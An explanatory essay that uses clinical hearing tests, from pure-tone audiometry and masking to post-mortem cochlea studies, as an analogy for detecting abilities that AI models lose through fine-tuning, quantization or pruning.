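# Hearing tests as a model for detecting hidden capability damage in AI systems

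## What does a hearing test have in common with a test of an AI model?

A hearing test measures the quietest sounds a person can detect at a range of pitches. Clinicians use the result to judge whether the person has lost hearing, how much, and roughly where in the ear the fault lies. They rely on the person's responses because they cannot open a living patient's inner ear to look. Developers of AI systems similarly give a model a set of problems and count the right answers. Like clinicians, they worry that an ability can be lost while the usual scores stay about the same.

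Can the reasoning clinicians use to infer ear damage also detect abilities that an AI model has lost without its usual test scores showing it? And where does that reasoning fail, given that hearing tests miss some kinds of damage? Few if any published works compare the two fields directly, so the comparison is an argument by analogy, and the claims about hearing and the claims about AI each need their own evidence.

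### From the ear canal to the nerve

Sound is a pattern of pressure changes in the air. The ear canal carries it to the eardrum, which vibrates and moves three small bones in the middle ear. These bones matter because the inner ear contains fluid, which is much harder to move than air. The last bone pushes on a small opening called the oval window. The eardrum has about twenty times the area of this window, so the pressure on the fluid is about twenty times that of the original sound (Natarajan, Batts and Stankovic, *Noise-Induced Hearing Loss*, 2023).

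The fluid fills the cochlea, a coiled tube with a flexible strip, the basilar membrane, running along its length. The strip is narrow and stiff at the end near the oval window and wide and soft at the far end, so high tones shake the near end most and low tones the far end. Testing each pitch separately therefore gives some information about where in the cochlea a problem is. A person who struggles only with high tones probably has trouble near the oval window.

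Two kinds of sensory cell sit on the membrane, each with a bundle of fine hairs that bend when the membrane moves. A human ear has about 12,000 outer hair cells and 3,500 inner ones, according to Natarajan and colleagues. The outer hair cells lengthen and shorten in response to the vibration, which amplifies it. This makes soft sounds detectable and helps the ear tell pitches apart. The inner hair cells turn vibration into nerve signals. When their hairs bend, channels open, charged particles flow in, and the cell releases a chemical messenger across a synapse, the junction between the cell and a nerve fibre. *Is there an unmet medical need for improved hearing restoration?* (Wolf, Kusch and colleagues, 2022) reports that each inner hair cell connects to between about 5 and 30 of these fibres. Louder sounds make the fibres fire faster and activate more of them. Together, the fibres form the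 hearing nerve, which runs to the brain.

A fault in the outer or middle ear, such as a plug of wax, causes conductive hearing loss, in which weakened sound reaches a cochlea that may be healthy. A fault in the cochlea or the hearing nerve causes sensorineural loss, which is more common and usually permanent because humans do not regrow the cochlea's hair cells. Clinicians distinguish the two partly by comparing how well a person hears sound sent through the ear canal with how well they hear vibration applied to the skull.

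Doctors cannot check the result of a hearing test by examining a living patient's inner ear under a microscope. "The inner ear cannot be biopsied today," Landegger, Vasilijic and colleagues wrote in *Cytokine Levels in Inner Ear Fluid of Young and Aged Mice* (2019), citing its small size, its casing of dense bone and its complicated shape. Taking tissue from a working cochlea also puts the patient's hearing and balance at risk, which *Utility of cochlear perilymph biomarkers for hearing loss* gives as a reason so little is known about the causes of sensorineural hearing loss. Surgeons sometimes remove the balance organs of people with disabling vertigo who have already lost their hearing, and *Proteome of normal human perilymph and perilymph from people with disabling vertigo* describes that operation as a rare chance to obtain inner-ear tissue from living people.

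Conventional CT and hospital MRI scanners cannot show individual hair cells. *The State of High‐Resolution Imaging of the Human Inner Ear* (Batts, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives the length of a hair cell as 30 to 70 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). A pixel of a conventional CT scan covers 200 micrometres or more, and a strong hospital MRI machine resolves about 500 at best. The paper adds that ordinary hearing tests show the severity and general type of a loss but not the number or health of the cells. Most of what scientists know about those cells comes from animals and from the ears of dead donors.

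### Levels, thresholds and errors

The decibel is a logarithmic unit for comparing one level of sound with another. For sound pressure the formula is

L = 20 × log₁₀(p / p₀)

where p is the pressure of the sound and p₀ is a reference of 20 micropascals. An international agreement fixed that reference as a reasonable approximation to the quietest 1,000 Hz tone that healthy young adults can hear, according to Spankovich. Every 20 decibels multiplies the pressure by ten, so ordinary conversation, at about 60 decibels, has a thousand times the reference pressure. Levels on this scale carry the label dB SPL, for sound pressure level.

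Clinics use a second scale, decibels of hearing level (dB HL), which sets zero separately at each frequency, at the level where a typical young, healthy listener just detects the tone. Human ears are much less sensitive to a 250 Hz tone than to a 1,000 Hz tone, so on the pressure scale a healthy listener's results would trace a curve that is awkward to read. The second scale removes that curve. A threshold of 40 dB HL means that a tone has to be 40 decibels stronger for this person than for the typical listener, whatever the pitch. The zero is a convention, and it has changed over time. An American standard of 1951 put it at 16.5 dB SPL for a 1,000 Hz tone and a later one put it at 6.5, so an ear that had not changed would have measured 10 decibels worse under the new standard.

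An audiogram charts these thresholds, with frequency along the bottom and hearing level running downwards, so worse hearing appears lower on the page. The British Society of Audiology's *Pure-tone air-conduction and bone-conduction threshold audiometry with and without masking* (2018) specifies six basic frequencies from 250 to 8,000 Hz, which cover most of speech but only part of the 20 to 20,000 Hz that a young ear can hear. Some inner-ear damage leaves the audiogram normal.

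The word "threshold" suggests a sharp line between sounds a person hears and sounds a person does not, and no such line exists. Near the limit of hearing, the same listener catches a tone on one trial and misses it on the next. If a tester plays many tones at each of several levels and plots the percentage detected against the level, the points form a rising S-shaped curve called the psychometric function. A common way to write it is

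P(x) = Φ((x − θ) / σ)

Here P is the chance of success at level x, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a standard S-curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The threshold θ is the level at which the chance of success is one half, and it sets the curve's position. A larger σ makes the curve rise more gradually. At one σ above the threshold, the chance of success is about 84%.

Shepherd and Hautus (2024), in *New approaches to the single-interval adjustment matrix yes-no task*, measured such a curve with 27 listeners who reported no hearing trouble. The listeners sat in a sound-attenuating chamber and tried to detect a 1,000 Hz tone lasting a hundredth of a second. A curve of this family fitted their pooled answers almost perfectly. It crossed 50% at 19.82 dB SPL, within one decibel of the average thresholds from three faster procedures that estimate the threshold without tracing the whole curve.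 That is well above the level clinics define as zero for the same pitch, largely because so brief a tone is harder to hear than the one- to three-second tones clinics use. The listeners' thresholds also shifted over ten rounds of testing, which Shepherd and Hautus attributed to practice. The measured threshold therefore depends on the stimulus and the listener's familiarity with the task as well as on the ear.

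Clinics rarely have time to measure the full curve, so they approximate its midpoint. The British Society of Audiology defines threshold as the lowest level at which a person responds at least twice and in at least half of a series of trials with rising loudness.

Deciding whether a hearing threshold is normal requires a cutoff, and sources differ slightly on where to set it. *Audiogram Interpretation*, in the online medical reference StatPearls, counts thresholds up to 25 dB HL as normal, while Auditory Neuroscience's *dB HL* sets the limit at 20. Sensitivity and specificity describe the two kinds of error that any cutoff produces. Sensitivity is the share of damaged cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of undamaged cases that it clears.

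Suppose that 40 people out of 200 have damaged inner ears, and that a test flags 30 of those 40 and 16 of the 160 healthy people. Its sensitivity is 30/40, or 75%, and its specificity is 144/160, or 90%. Those are respectable figures, but about a third of the people it flags (16 of 46) are healthy. A laxer cutoff would catch more of the damaged ears but also flag more healthy people. The share of flagged people who are healthy also grows as damage gets rarer, which is one reason to distrust striking patterns. StatPearls reports that only 15% of patients with a U-shaped dip in the middle of the audiogram, a pattern often taken as a sign of inherited hearing loss, are found to have that diagnosis.

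### Models and capability damage

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. It writes by repeatedly picking a piece and adding it to the text. The calculation uses weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts gradually to improve the predictions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right.

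Developers usually modify a model after training it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to improve its answers to medical questions. Quantization stores or computes the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and cost. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. Pruning removes weights, layers or other parts of the model. All three change the model's calculations, and any of them can make it lose an ability that the developers didn't intend to change.

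Capability damage is a loss of ability in a model relative to a reference copy, which is an earlier or unaltered version of the same model. If the reference copy solves 82% of some kind of task and the altered copy solves 74% under the same conditions, the measured loss is 8 percentage points. The measured loss depends on which reference is used. If a developer fine-tunes a model and then quantizes it, the reference could be the original model or the fine-tuned one, and the quantized model may have lost a good deal relative to one but nothing relative to the other.

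Audiologists usually can't make this kind of comparison, because few patients bring a record of their own hearing at twenty. The zero on an audiogram is based on the hearing of healthy young listeners instead. Someone whose threshold at 4,000 Hz has gone from −5 to 20 dB HL has lost 25 decibels but still counts as normal by either of the cutoffs above. A developer who has kept a model's old weights can run them again on the same questions. A customer who uses the model over the internet may not be able to make the comparison, particularly once the company has withdrawn the older version.

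The definition leaves out two things that can look like damage from outside. One is an ability the model never had. If neither copy can translate Welsh, the altered copy has not lost that ability. The other is a serving fault, an error in the software or settings around a model that worsens its answers while the weights stay the same. For example, the software might cut off the end of long questions or lay out the user's text in a format the model was not trained on. The closest equivalent in hearing is wax in the ear canal. A developer can partly distinguish such a fault from damage by checking whether the weight file matches the reference copy bit for bit, since identical weights cannot have lost anything. The distinction is less clear when the serving software rounds the weights as it loads them. It seems cleaner to call that quantization, because the numbers used in the calculation have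 changed.

### Two ways of being closed

Batts and colleagues call the living human cochlea a "black box", and AI researchers use the same phrase for models, though the two situations are quite different.

An outside user of a hosted model sends in text and gets text back. The weights are on the company's computers, so the user has to infer anything about them from the model's answers. A test that uses only a system's inputs and outputs is called a black-box test, and in this respect testing a hosted model is much like testing a patient's hearing in a clinic.

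A developer, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public), can read every weight. They can also copy the model, alter one part, run it a thousand times and put the part back. But they often cannot say what the weights are for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, calls the way models acquire capabilities and behave "often difficult to predict, even for developers". The clinician has nearly the opposite problem, because anatomists know fairly well what an outer hair cell does, but the clinician cannot see the ones in a given patient.

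Researchers are working on that anatomy, and by late 2026 AI models were doing some of the reading. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to expose capabilities that would otherwise "remain opaque even for open-weight models". *WeightBench* (2026) sets AI agents 42 tasks on the weights of other networks. In ten of them, the agent has to work out properties of a network, such as what concept a round of fine-tuning taught it, from its weights without running the network. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra has managed some reading of this kind. In the first demonstration, according to *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Astra read small networks from their raw weights alone but relied on code and repeated evaluation to edit larger language models. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that one of Astra's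 characteristic errors is assuming that networks with similar weights behave alike. That mistake matters to a developer looking for capability damage, because a small change in the weights may remove an ability and a large one may leave it intact. To find out, the developer still has to give both copies of the model the same problems.

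## How does a clinician infer inner-ear damage from a patient's responses?

Clinicians locate the source of a hearing loss by sending sound into the ear by more than one route and comparing the thresholds. Each threshold is based only on the patient's button presses, so how the tester collects them matters a lot.

### Finding one threshold

Audiologists call the usual procedure the modified Hughson-Westlake method, a label that Grason-Stadler's *Pure Tone Audiometry*, an equipment maker's guide, also uses. After each response the tester makes the tone 10 dB weaker, and after each failure to respond 5 dB stronger. In the version that the British Society of Audiology recommends, the tester starts with a tone the person can clearly hear, such as 40 dB HL for someone who seems to hear normally. A run at 1,000 Hz might go like this:

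| Stage | Levels played (dB HL) | Did the patient respond? |
|---|---|---|
| First descent | 40, 30, 20, 10 | yes, yes, yes, no |
| First ascent | 15, 20 | no, yes |
| Second ascent | 10, 15, 20, 25 | no, no, no, yes |
| Third ascent | 15, 20 | no, yes |

The threshold is 20 dB because the patient responded at that level on two of the three ascents and never at 15 dB. Only responses on ascents count, so the one at 20 dB on the way down is ignored.

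This run meets the British rule of at least two responses on at least half of the ascents. It also meets the minimum of two responses out of three presentations at one level, set by the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) in *Guidelines for Manual Pure-Tone Threshold Audiometry* (2005). The British procedure dates from 2018 and was due for review in 2023. The British Society of Audiology's *Guidance Documents* page still lists it as current, but a working group was revisiting it in February 2026, according to *Pure tone audiometry* (2026), a University of Salford notice of a talk by the society's chair.

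The tester guards against guessing in several ways. The tester varies the length of each tone between one and three seconds, and varies the silences too. The patient has to hold the button down for as long as the tone lasts, so someone who presses in a rhythm, or just hopes a tone is playing, will soon get the starts and stops wrong. After testing the other frequencies in the first ear, the tester goes back to 1,000 Hz. If the new threshold differs from the old one by more than 5 dB, the tester has to find out why.

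### How repeatable is it?

Some of the variation between tests comes from chance alone. Suppose a listener's psychometric curve has its midpoint at 18 dB and a σ of 3 dB. They would hear a 15 dB tone about 16% of the time and a 20 dB tone about 75% of the time. If the responses are independent, the British rule gives a threshold of 20 dB on roughly three runs in four, and 15 or 25 dB on nearly all the others. Even though the ear hasn't changed, the differences between pairs of runs have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of a little over 3 dB.

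Real differences are larger, since earphones sit slightly differently each time and attention wanders. Masalski and Kręcicki (2013), in *Self-Test Web-Based Pure-Tone Audiometry*, gathered results from three clinical studies that tested the same people more than once. The standard deviation of the differences between tests averaged 6.0 dB across frequencies, ranging from 4.8 dB at 2,000 Hz to 7.1 dB at 250 Hz. Each difference includes the errors of two tests, so they divided this average by the square root of two to estimate the error of a single threshold at about 4.25 dB. *Biological Calibration for Web-Based Hearing Tests* reports a similar spread between tests, 5.37 dB, in 25 people aged 22 to 35.

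Sørensen, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *AMTAS and user-operated smartphone research application audiometry*, had 58 people test themselves twice on a computer and twice on a phone. They report standard deviations of 3.1 to 5.8 dB, lower than the clinical figures, but they calculated these from absolute differences, ignoring whether the second threshold was higher or lower. If the differences are normally distributed around zero, this makes the standard deviation about 40% smaller, so self-testing is probably not more repeatable than a clinic's test.

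If differences between repeat tests have a standard deviation of 6 dB, about one repeat test in ten on an unchanged ear will differ from the first by 10 dB or more at any given frequency. A 10 dB drop at one frequency is therefore weak evidence of damage, but the same drop at several neighbouring frequencies is stronger evidence unless a badly placed earphone caused it.

### Which ear responded?

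An earphone delivers its tone to one ear, but a loud enough tone also vibrates the skull and reaches the cochlea on the other side. The British Society of Audiology says the tone loses 40 to 80 dB on the way across with earphones that sit on or around the ear, and at least 55 dB with earphones that fit inside the canal.

Suppose a patient's right ear has a threshold of 10 dB, the left ear has a true threshold of 80 dB, and sound loses 50 dB crossing the head. When the tester plays a 60 dB tone to the left ear, 10 dB reaches the right cochlea and the patient presses the button. The left ear appears to have a threshold of 60 dB, although it detected nothing. Asking the patient which side the tone was on isn't a reliable check, because many people find this hard to judge.

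Testers solve the problem by masking, which means playing a steady noise into the better ear to raise its threshold by a known amount. They start with noise at that ear's own threshold, increase it in steps of 10 dB, and find the other ear's threshold again at each step. This patient's results would be:

| Noise in the right ear (dB) | Apparent threshold of the left ear (dB HL) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60 |
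| 20 | 70 |
| 30 | 80 |
| 40 | 80 |
| 50 | 80 |

While the right ear is still picking up the tones, each extra 10 dB of noise raises the apparent threshold by 10 dB. Once the left ear is hearing them, more noise makes no difference. In the British procedure, the tester accepts a threshold when three successive noise levels give the same result, allowing one of the three to be off by 5 dB. Very strong noise would cross the head too and mask the left ear. If the ear under test has a conductive loss and the other has at least a moderate loss, there may be no noise level that masks the other ear without also masking the ear under test.

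Masking matters even more when the tester vibrates the skull, because the vibration reaches both cochleas with little or no loss. Without noise in the right ear, this patient would respond to about 10 dB of vibration wherever the tester put the vibrator. The left ear would then have an air threshold of 80 dB and an apparent bone threshold of 10 dB, a pattern that would wrongly suggest a middle-ear fault.

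### Bypassing the middle ear

A vibrator pressed against the bone behind the ear stimulates the cochlea more or less directly, bypassing the outer and middle ear.

Take two patients who both have an air threshold of 50 dB at 1,000 Hz. One has a bone threshold of 10 dB and the other of 45 dB. In the simplest model,

A = C + S  
B = S  
so A − B = C

where A is the air threshold, B is the bone threshold, C is the loss in the outer or middle ear, and S is the loss in the cochlea or nerve. The losses add up because decibels are logarithmic. A middle ear that passes on a tenth of the usual pressure costs 20 dB, a cochlea that needs ten times the usual pressure costs another 20, and a person with both faults needs a hundred times the pressure, or 40 dB.

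For the patient with the 10 dB bone threshold, C is 40 and S is 10, so the fault is in the outer or middle ear and the cochlea is close to normal. For the patient with the 45 dB bone threshold, C is 5 and S is 45, so the fault is in the cochlea or the nerve. The air threshold alone could not distinguish the two patients. Comparing it with the bone threshold does, because both routes share every stage from the cochlea onwards, but bone vibration skips the outer and middle ear. A loss that appears on both routes is therefore in the cochlea or the nerve, while a loss that appears only through the air is in the outer or middle ear.

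The 5 dB gap is too small to mean anything. *Influence of transducer types on bone conduction hearing thresholds* cites an earlier finding that the air-bone gap in people with normal middle ears averages 0 dB, with a standard deviation of 5 dB. Measurement error alone would account for that spread, since the difference between two thresholds, each uncertain by 4.25 dB, has a standard deviation of 6 dB. A 40 dB gap is far outside the normal spread.

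Many patients have both kinds of loss. In otosclerosis, abnormal bone growth typically immobilizes the last of the three middle-ear bones. The patients in *Role of computed tomography in the preoperative diagnosis of otosclerosis* had average air thresholds of 51.7 dB and bone thresholds of 25.6 dB, a gap of 26.1 dB. The formula would attribute about half of their loss to the middle ear and half to the cochlea or nerve. That probably overstates the inner-ear share, because the middle-ear bones contribute a little to hearing by vibration, so immobilizing one of them also worsens the bone threshold.

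The bypass can fail in other ways:

- The vibrator also radiates some sound into the air. *Acoustic Radiation Effects On Bone Conduction Threshold Measurement* describes how this sound can enter the ear canal, in which case the patient may be responding to an airborne tone and the bone threshold looks better than it is.
- Patients can feel strong low-pitched vibration. The British Society of Audiology warns that this can happen at levels as low as 25 dB at 250 Hz and 55 dB at 500 Hz, so a profoundly deaf person may seem to have a large air-bone gap. It recommends bone testing only from 500 to 2,000 Hz in normal practice, whereas ASHA goes from 250 to 4,000.
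- Testers have expectations. *Influence of transducer types on bone conduction hearing thresholds* also cites a comparison of manual and automated tests in which the manual ones showed signs of bias towards positive gaps.
- Some inner ears produce a genuine gap. *Effect of High Jugular Bulb on the Hearing Loss Characteristics* measured patients with a large vestibular aqueduct, a malformation of a channel leading from the inner ear. Their average gaps were around 40 dB at 250 Hz and 20 dB at 1,000 Hz. The usual explanation is that the wide channel acts as an extra opening in the cochlea's casing, through which the energy of airborne sound escapes.

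The last of these is the most awkward for the simple model, because the measurements are right and the conclusion is still wrong.

In *20Q*, an interview with a veteran audiologist, Hall (2026) argues that most adults don't need the bone test. More than 95% of adult patients have normal middle ears, and two quick physical measurements can confirm this. One tracks how the eardrum responds to changes in air pressure, and the other detects the reflex that tightens a small muscle at loud sounds. If both are normal, C is close to zero and the whole air threshold can be attributed to S. The argument seems sound for those patients, and it relies on the same known sequence of stages. Most American audiologists have not adopted this approach. Hall cites an analysis of Medicare records that found 90% of them regularly using air, bone and speech tests much like those the US military assembled in the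 1940s.

### The shape of the audiogram

Each frequency has its own place along the basilar membrane, so the pattern of a sensorineural loss gives some idea of where the cochlea is damaged. In age-related loss, thresholds are usually near normal at low pitches and get steadily worse towards high ones. After years of loud noise, hearing is typically worst near 4,000 Hz and somewhat better above it, a pattern called a notch. A worker with thresholds of 10 dB at 1,000 Hz, 15 at 2,000, 45 at 4,000 and 20 at 8,000 has this notch. The common explanation is that the ear canal resonates at around 3,000 Hz, which strengthens that part of the noise, and that intense sound does most harm slightly above its own frequency. Middle-ear faults, by contrast, often raise thresholds by a similar amount across the range.

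The tester can miss a notch by testing too few frequencies. The basic British set goes from 2,000 to 4,000 to 8,000 Hz, and testers add the frequencies in between when needed. ASHA recommends testing 3,000 and 6,000 Hz routinely, partly because claims for work-related hearing loss often depend on results at those frequencies.

Even a clear audiogram shape only hints at the cause. A notch is stronger evidence of noise damage if the patient has worked in noise. Textbook patterns, such as the U-shaped dip described earlier, often turn out to have another explanation. Researchers who compared audiograms with the same people's ears after death found that thresholds were a poor guide to which cells were missing. Shape also doesn't distinguish cochlear damage from nerve damage. Patients with nerve disorders can have a hearing loss of any degree and any shape, according to the textbook chapter *Behavioral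 Tests for Audiological Diagnosis* (2020).

### What speech adds

Tone tests measure what a person can detect, but people mostly come to a clinic because they have trouble understanding speech. Audiologists therefore also read or play lists of words. The guide to audiometers from ANSI, the American standards body, describes two measures. The speech reception threshold is the lowest level at which the person can repeat half of the words correctly. The word recognition score is the share of the presented words they repeat correctly, and testers usually measure it at a comfortable level in a quiet room.

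The speech reception threshold is mainly a check on the tone results. It should be close to the average of the tone thresholds at the middle frequencies, which carry much of speech. If those average 50 dB and the patient repeats half the words at 20 dB, something is wrong with the tone results, possibly because the patient is feigning a loss. Hall thinks this check wastes five minutes for most adults, since poor attention or a misunderstood instruction would affect both measurements. That objection is fair when the two agree, because they may share an error. It is weaker when they differ by 30 dB, because the tester would never have noticed the problem without the speech test.

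The word recognition score gives a better indication of where the damage is. A person with a purely conductive loss usually recognizes words well once they are loud enough, because the cochlea and nerve work normally. With a sensorineural loss, louder words may still be unclear. A tumour on the hearing nerve can lower the score more than expected from the audiogram, and in some patients the score falls as the words get louder, a pattern called rollover.

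Barrett (2008), in *Development of an Evidence Based Referral Protocol for Early Diagnosis*, reviewed 328 patients whom doctors at an American military hospital had sent for MRI scans because they suspected a problem beyond the cochlea. Rollover, ringing in only one ear, and a difference in word scores between the ears all distinguished the patients with nerve tumours from those with clear scans. The best statistical combination of test results and symptoms identified 81% of the tumours and correctly cleared 83% of the other patients. Barrett developed and tested the combination on the same patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

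### Cochlea or nerve?

Comparing air and bone conduction can't distinguish hair-cell damage from nerve damage, because airborne sound and vibration both pass through the hair cells and then the nerve. No routine tone test bypasses the hair cells to stimulate the nerve directly. In the 1960s and 1970s, audiologists tried to tell the two apart with tests that looked for different kinds of abnormality in how patients heard sounds loud enough for them to hear. They were mostly looking for vestibular schwannomas, benign tumours that grow on the balance and hearing nerve.

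Tone decay is the best known of these tests. Raymond Carhart, who had put together the wartime test battery, described it in 1957. The tester plays a continuous tone at the patient's threshold and times how long the patient can hear it. If the tone fades before a minute is up, the tester raises it by 5 dB without a break and starts timing again. The test ends when the patient hears the tone for a full 60 seconds or the equipment reaches its limit. Someone with a threshold of 35 dB who needs 75 dB to hear the tone for the full minute has 40 dB of tone decay. People with normal hearing or a conductive loss show little or none, and cochlear damage may produce up to about 30 dB. By the usual convention, anything above 30 dB suggests damage to the nerve, where damaged fibres cannot sustain their response to a constant sound.

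In another test, the patient compared the loudness of tones in each ear. Outer hair cells mainly amplify soft sounds, so a person who has lost them misses quiet tones but may hear loud ones as loudly as before. A tone 30 dB above threshold in the damaged ear might sound as loud as one 60 dB above threshold in the healthy ear. Audiologists expected this unusually fast growth in loudness with cochlear damage but not with nerve damage.

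The tests turned out to be rather poor, although both ideas are reasonable. *Special audiometric test battery in 121 proved acoustic tumors* (1976) covered 118 patients with surgically confirmed tumours. Tone decay detected 77% of the tumours and the whole battery detected 89%, while the other 11% showed no sign on any hearing test. Because every patient had a tumour, the study could not measure the tests' false-alarm rate. Turner and colleagues reviewed over 170 papers in *Clinical performance of audiological and related diagnostic tests* (1984) and found that the behavioural tests had sensitivities of 45 to 70% and specificities of 82 to 93%, according to Murnane's *Screening for Retrocochlear Pathology* (2006).

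A Brazilian *Clinical practice guideline* (2026) cites a review in which MRI found a vestibular schwannoma in 3.66% of patients who had suddenly lost hearing in one ear. At that rate, about 37 of every 1,000 such patients would have the tumour. A behavioural test at the top of both of Turner's ranges would catch 26 of them and miss 11, and would also flag about 67 people who had no tumour. The doctor would want a scan after a positive result to check whether it was real, and after a negative result because the test misses nearly a third of the tumours.

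Physical measurements were the first to replace the behavioural tests. According to Hall, tests of the muscle reflex and recordings of the brainstem's electrical response to sound arrived in the 1970s and were quicker, more accurate and less dependent on the patient's effort. *Diagnostics and therapy of sudden hearing loss* reports that MRI became the standard from the late 1980s because it detected smaller tumours than the brainstem recordings did. Murnane points out that Turner's review predates the sharpest MRI scans, so its figures come mostly from large tumours. The same hearing tests would presumably miss even more of the small tumours that doctors now find.

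A hospital scanner cannot resolve a hair cell, but it can show a tumour a few millimetres across. Once clinicians could see these tumours on a scan, they had much less reason to infer them from responses to tones, and Grason-Stadler's *Tone Decay Test* now calls tone decay a "legacy test". Hearing tests still help to decide who gets a scan, since MRI is expensive and unsuitable for some people with pacemakers or metal implants. The usual reason for a scan is a difference in hearing between the ears. One rule in *Behavioral Tests for Audiological Diagnosis* requires a difference of at least 15 dB at two or more frequencies. It has a specificity of 90% but detects only half of the tumours.

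### What the inference depends on

A clinician who infers cochlear damage from a patient's button presses relies on at least six assumptions. Anyone applying this reasoning to AI models would have to find a counterpart for each assumption or proceed without one.

1. The stages come in a known order, and the tester has a way to skip some of them. Subtracting the bone threshold from the air threshold means something only because sound meets the middle ear before the cochlea. There is no equally simple way to skip the hair cells and test the nerve, which is why the behavioural tests had to look for indirect signs.

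2. Frequency corresponds to place in the cochlea. Without that map, a loss at 4,000 Hz would be a fact about one pitch and would give no clue to where the damage was.

3. Patients share the same anatomy. Clinicians apply what anatomists have learned from animals and dead donors to a living person they have never seen inside. The patients with a large vestibular aqueduct show what happens when the assumption fails.

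4. There are norms from a healthy population. The audiogram's zero is one, and an international standard, ISO 7029, gives expected thresholds by age and sex. *Auditory capacity of the better-hearing ear in asymmetric hearing loss* used it to study people who are deaf on one side, and found that thresholds in their "good" ears were worse than expected at every frequency tested.

5. The stimuli are calibrated. If an earphone plays every tone 10 dB too weakly, every patient who uses it appears to have lost 10 dB. ASHA calls for a full calibration every year and basic checks every day. The American standard for audiometers, which ANSI reports was reissued in 2025 without technical changes, specifies what the equipment has to deliver.

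6. The subject cooperates. The patient has to understand the task, stay awake and press the button honestly. Varied timing and the repeat at 1,000 Hz catch some lapses, but a patient who hears a tone and consistently decides not to press leaves the same record as one who did not hear it.

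## Which inner-ear damage does the audiogram miss?

After a patient dies, pathologists can remove the inner ear, count its cells under a microscope and compare the count with the patient's last hearing test. This is the most direct check on what clinicians infer from an audiogram, and it shows that the inference works much better for some kinds of damage than for others.

### Checking audiograms against donated ears

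In 2016, researchers published a comparison of this kind covering 131 ears from 85 adults with sensorineural hearing loss from various causes. They charted the loss of hair cells and nerve cells along each cochlea, and the wasting of the stria vascularis, a tissue in the cochlea's wall that powers the hair cells. Then they matched each frequency on the audiogram to its place on the chart. The correlation between thresholds and damage was at most 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and often below 0.5. People with similar audiograms had widely different damage.

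*Age-Related Hearing Loss Is Dominated by Damage to Inner Ear Sensory Cells* (2020) seems to contradict this. It covers 120 ears, most with recent audiograms, and reports that the amount of hair cell loss predicts the degree of hearing loss well. *Human temporal bone studies* (2025), an analysis of 126 ears from a Boston hospital's archive, reports that hair cell loss and age together account for 63.1% of the variance in hearing thresholds.

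The results are closer than they look. A model that accounts for 63% of the variance has a correlation of about 0.79 with the thresholds, not far above 0.7. The model also combines both kinds of hair cell with age, while each of the 2016 correlations involved only one kind of damage. Some of the audiograms in the 2016 comparison were taken up to 22 years before the patient died, so the ears had time to get worse after the test.

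Most of the remaining disagreement disappears once we separate how much damage there is from which cells have it. A threshold of 50 dB at 4,000 Hz is fairly good evidence that many hair cells have died in the part of the cochlea that responds to that frequency, but poor evidence about whether they were inner or outer hair cells, or whether the nerve fibres behind them survive. In *Human temporal bone studies*, nerve damage and strial damage were both common in older ears, but adding them to the model of thresholds raised the explained variance only from 63.1% to 63.3%. So among people of the same age with the same hair cell loss, thresholds hardly depend on the state of the nerve, and a clinician can't infer its state from them.

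The shape of the audiogram doesn't help much either. Harold Schuknecht, an ear surgeon and pathologist, divided age-related hearing loss into types according to the damaged tissue. His group attributed 35% of cases to the stria, 31% to the nerve and only 12% to hair cells. According to *Human temporal bone studies*, the older charts recorded hair cells as all or nothing, which drastically understated their importance. *Age-Related Hearing Loss Is Dominated by Damage to Inner Ear Sensory Cells* adds that the slope of the audiogram does not reveal strial damage. This matters because researchers now testing treatments meant to regrow hair cells need to choose patients whose hearing loss comes from hair cell damage.

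Cell counts also miss some damage, because hair cells can be present but not work. *Hair cell loss* (Cortada, Levano and Bodmer, 2026) reviews many such cases. For example, outer hair cells need a protein called prestin to change length. Mice without prestin have hearing thresholds 40 to 60 dB worse than normal, although when young they still have their outer hair cells, which look healthy. A hearing test would detect this fault but a cell count would miss it, so some of the mismatch between audiograms and donated ears probably comes from the counts.

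### How many inner hair cells does an ear need?

Most old human ears have several kinds of damage at once, which makes it hard to tell what each kind does to hearing. Experimenters can separate them in chinchillas, because moderate doses of the cancer drug carboplatin kill the animals' inner hair cells and their nerve fibres fairly evenly along the cochlea but leave the outer hair cells intact. Chinchillas also hear much the same range of pitches as people do and learn listening tasks readily (Trevino, Lobarinas and colleagues, 2019, *The chinchilla animal model for hearing science and noise-induced hearing loss*).

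*Inner Hair Cell Loss Disrupts Hearing and Cochlear Function* (Salvi, Sun and colleagues, 2017) reviews a long series of these experiments. The experimenters trained chinchillas to respond to tones and measured their audiograms. They then gave the animals carboplatin, measured the audiograms again one to two months later, and removed the cochleas to count the cells.

Published accounts differ on how much inner hair cell loss the audiogram can miss. Salvi and colleagues report that thresholds rose very little in animals missing 40 to 60% of these cells, but in their summary they call thresholds surprisingly normal until the loss exceeded 80%. Trevino and colleagues also put the limit at 80%. *Insensitivity of the audiogram to carboplatin induced inner hair cell loss* (2013) reports only small effects even above 80%.

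These look like different descriptions of one gradual curve. Thresholds hardly changed when less than about 35% of the inner hair cells were missing. They rose slowly between 40 and 75% loss, and much faster past 80%. In animals that had lost 60 to 70% of these cells, thresholds in quiet rose by 3 to 5 dB. That could be called "unchanged", and a clinic would probably miss it among the ordinary differences between repeat tests.

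A rough calculation shows why such a large loss costs so little. Suppose that the brain averages the signals of many nerve fibres and that the random errors in those signals are independent. The error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of fibres. If only a fraction s of the fibres survives, the signal in each one has to be 1/√s times as strong to stand out as clearly as before. If that signal grows in proportion to sound pressure, the threshold rises by

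20 × log₁₀(1/√s) = 10 × log₁₀(1/s) decibels.

Losing half the fibres then reduces sensitivity by 3 dB, losing 65% by 4.6 dB, and losing 90% by 10 dB. The middle figure is close to what the experimenters measured. But the formula has no bend at 80%, so something else must happen there. Perhaps whole stretches of the cochlea have no working cells left.

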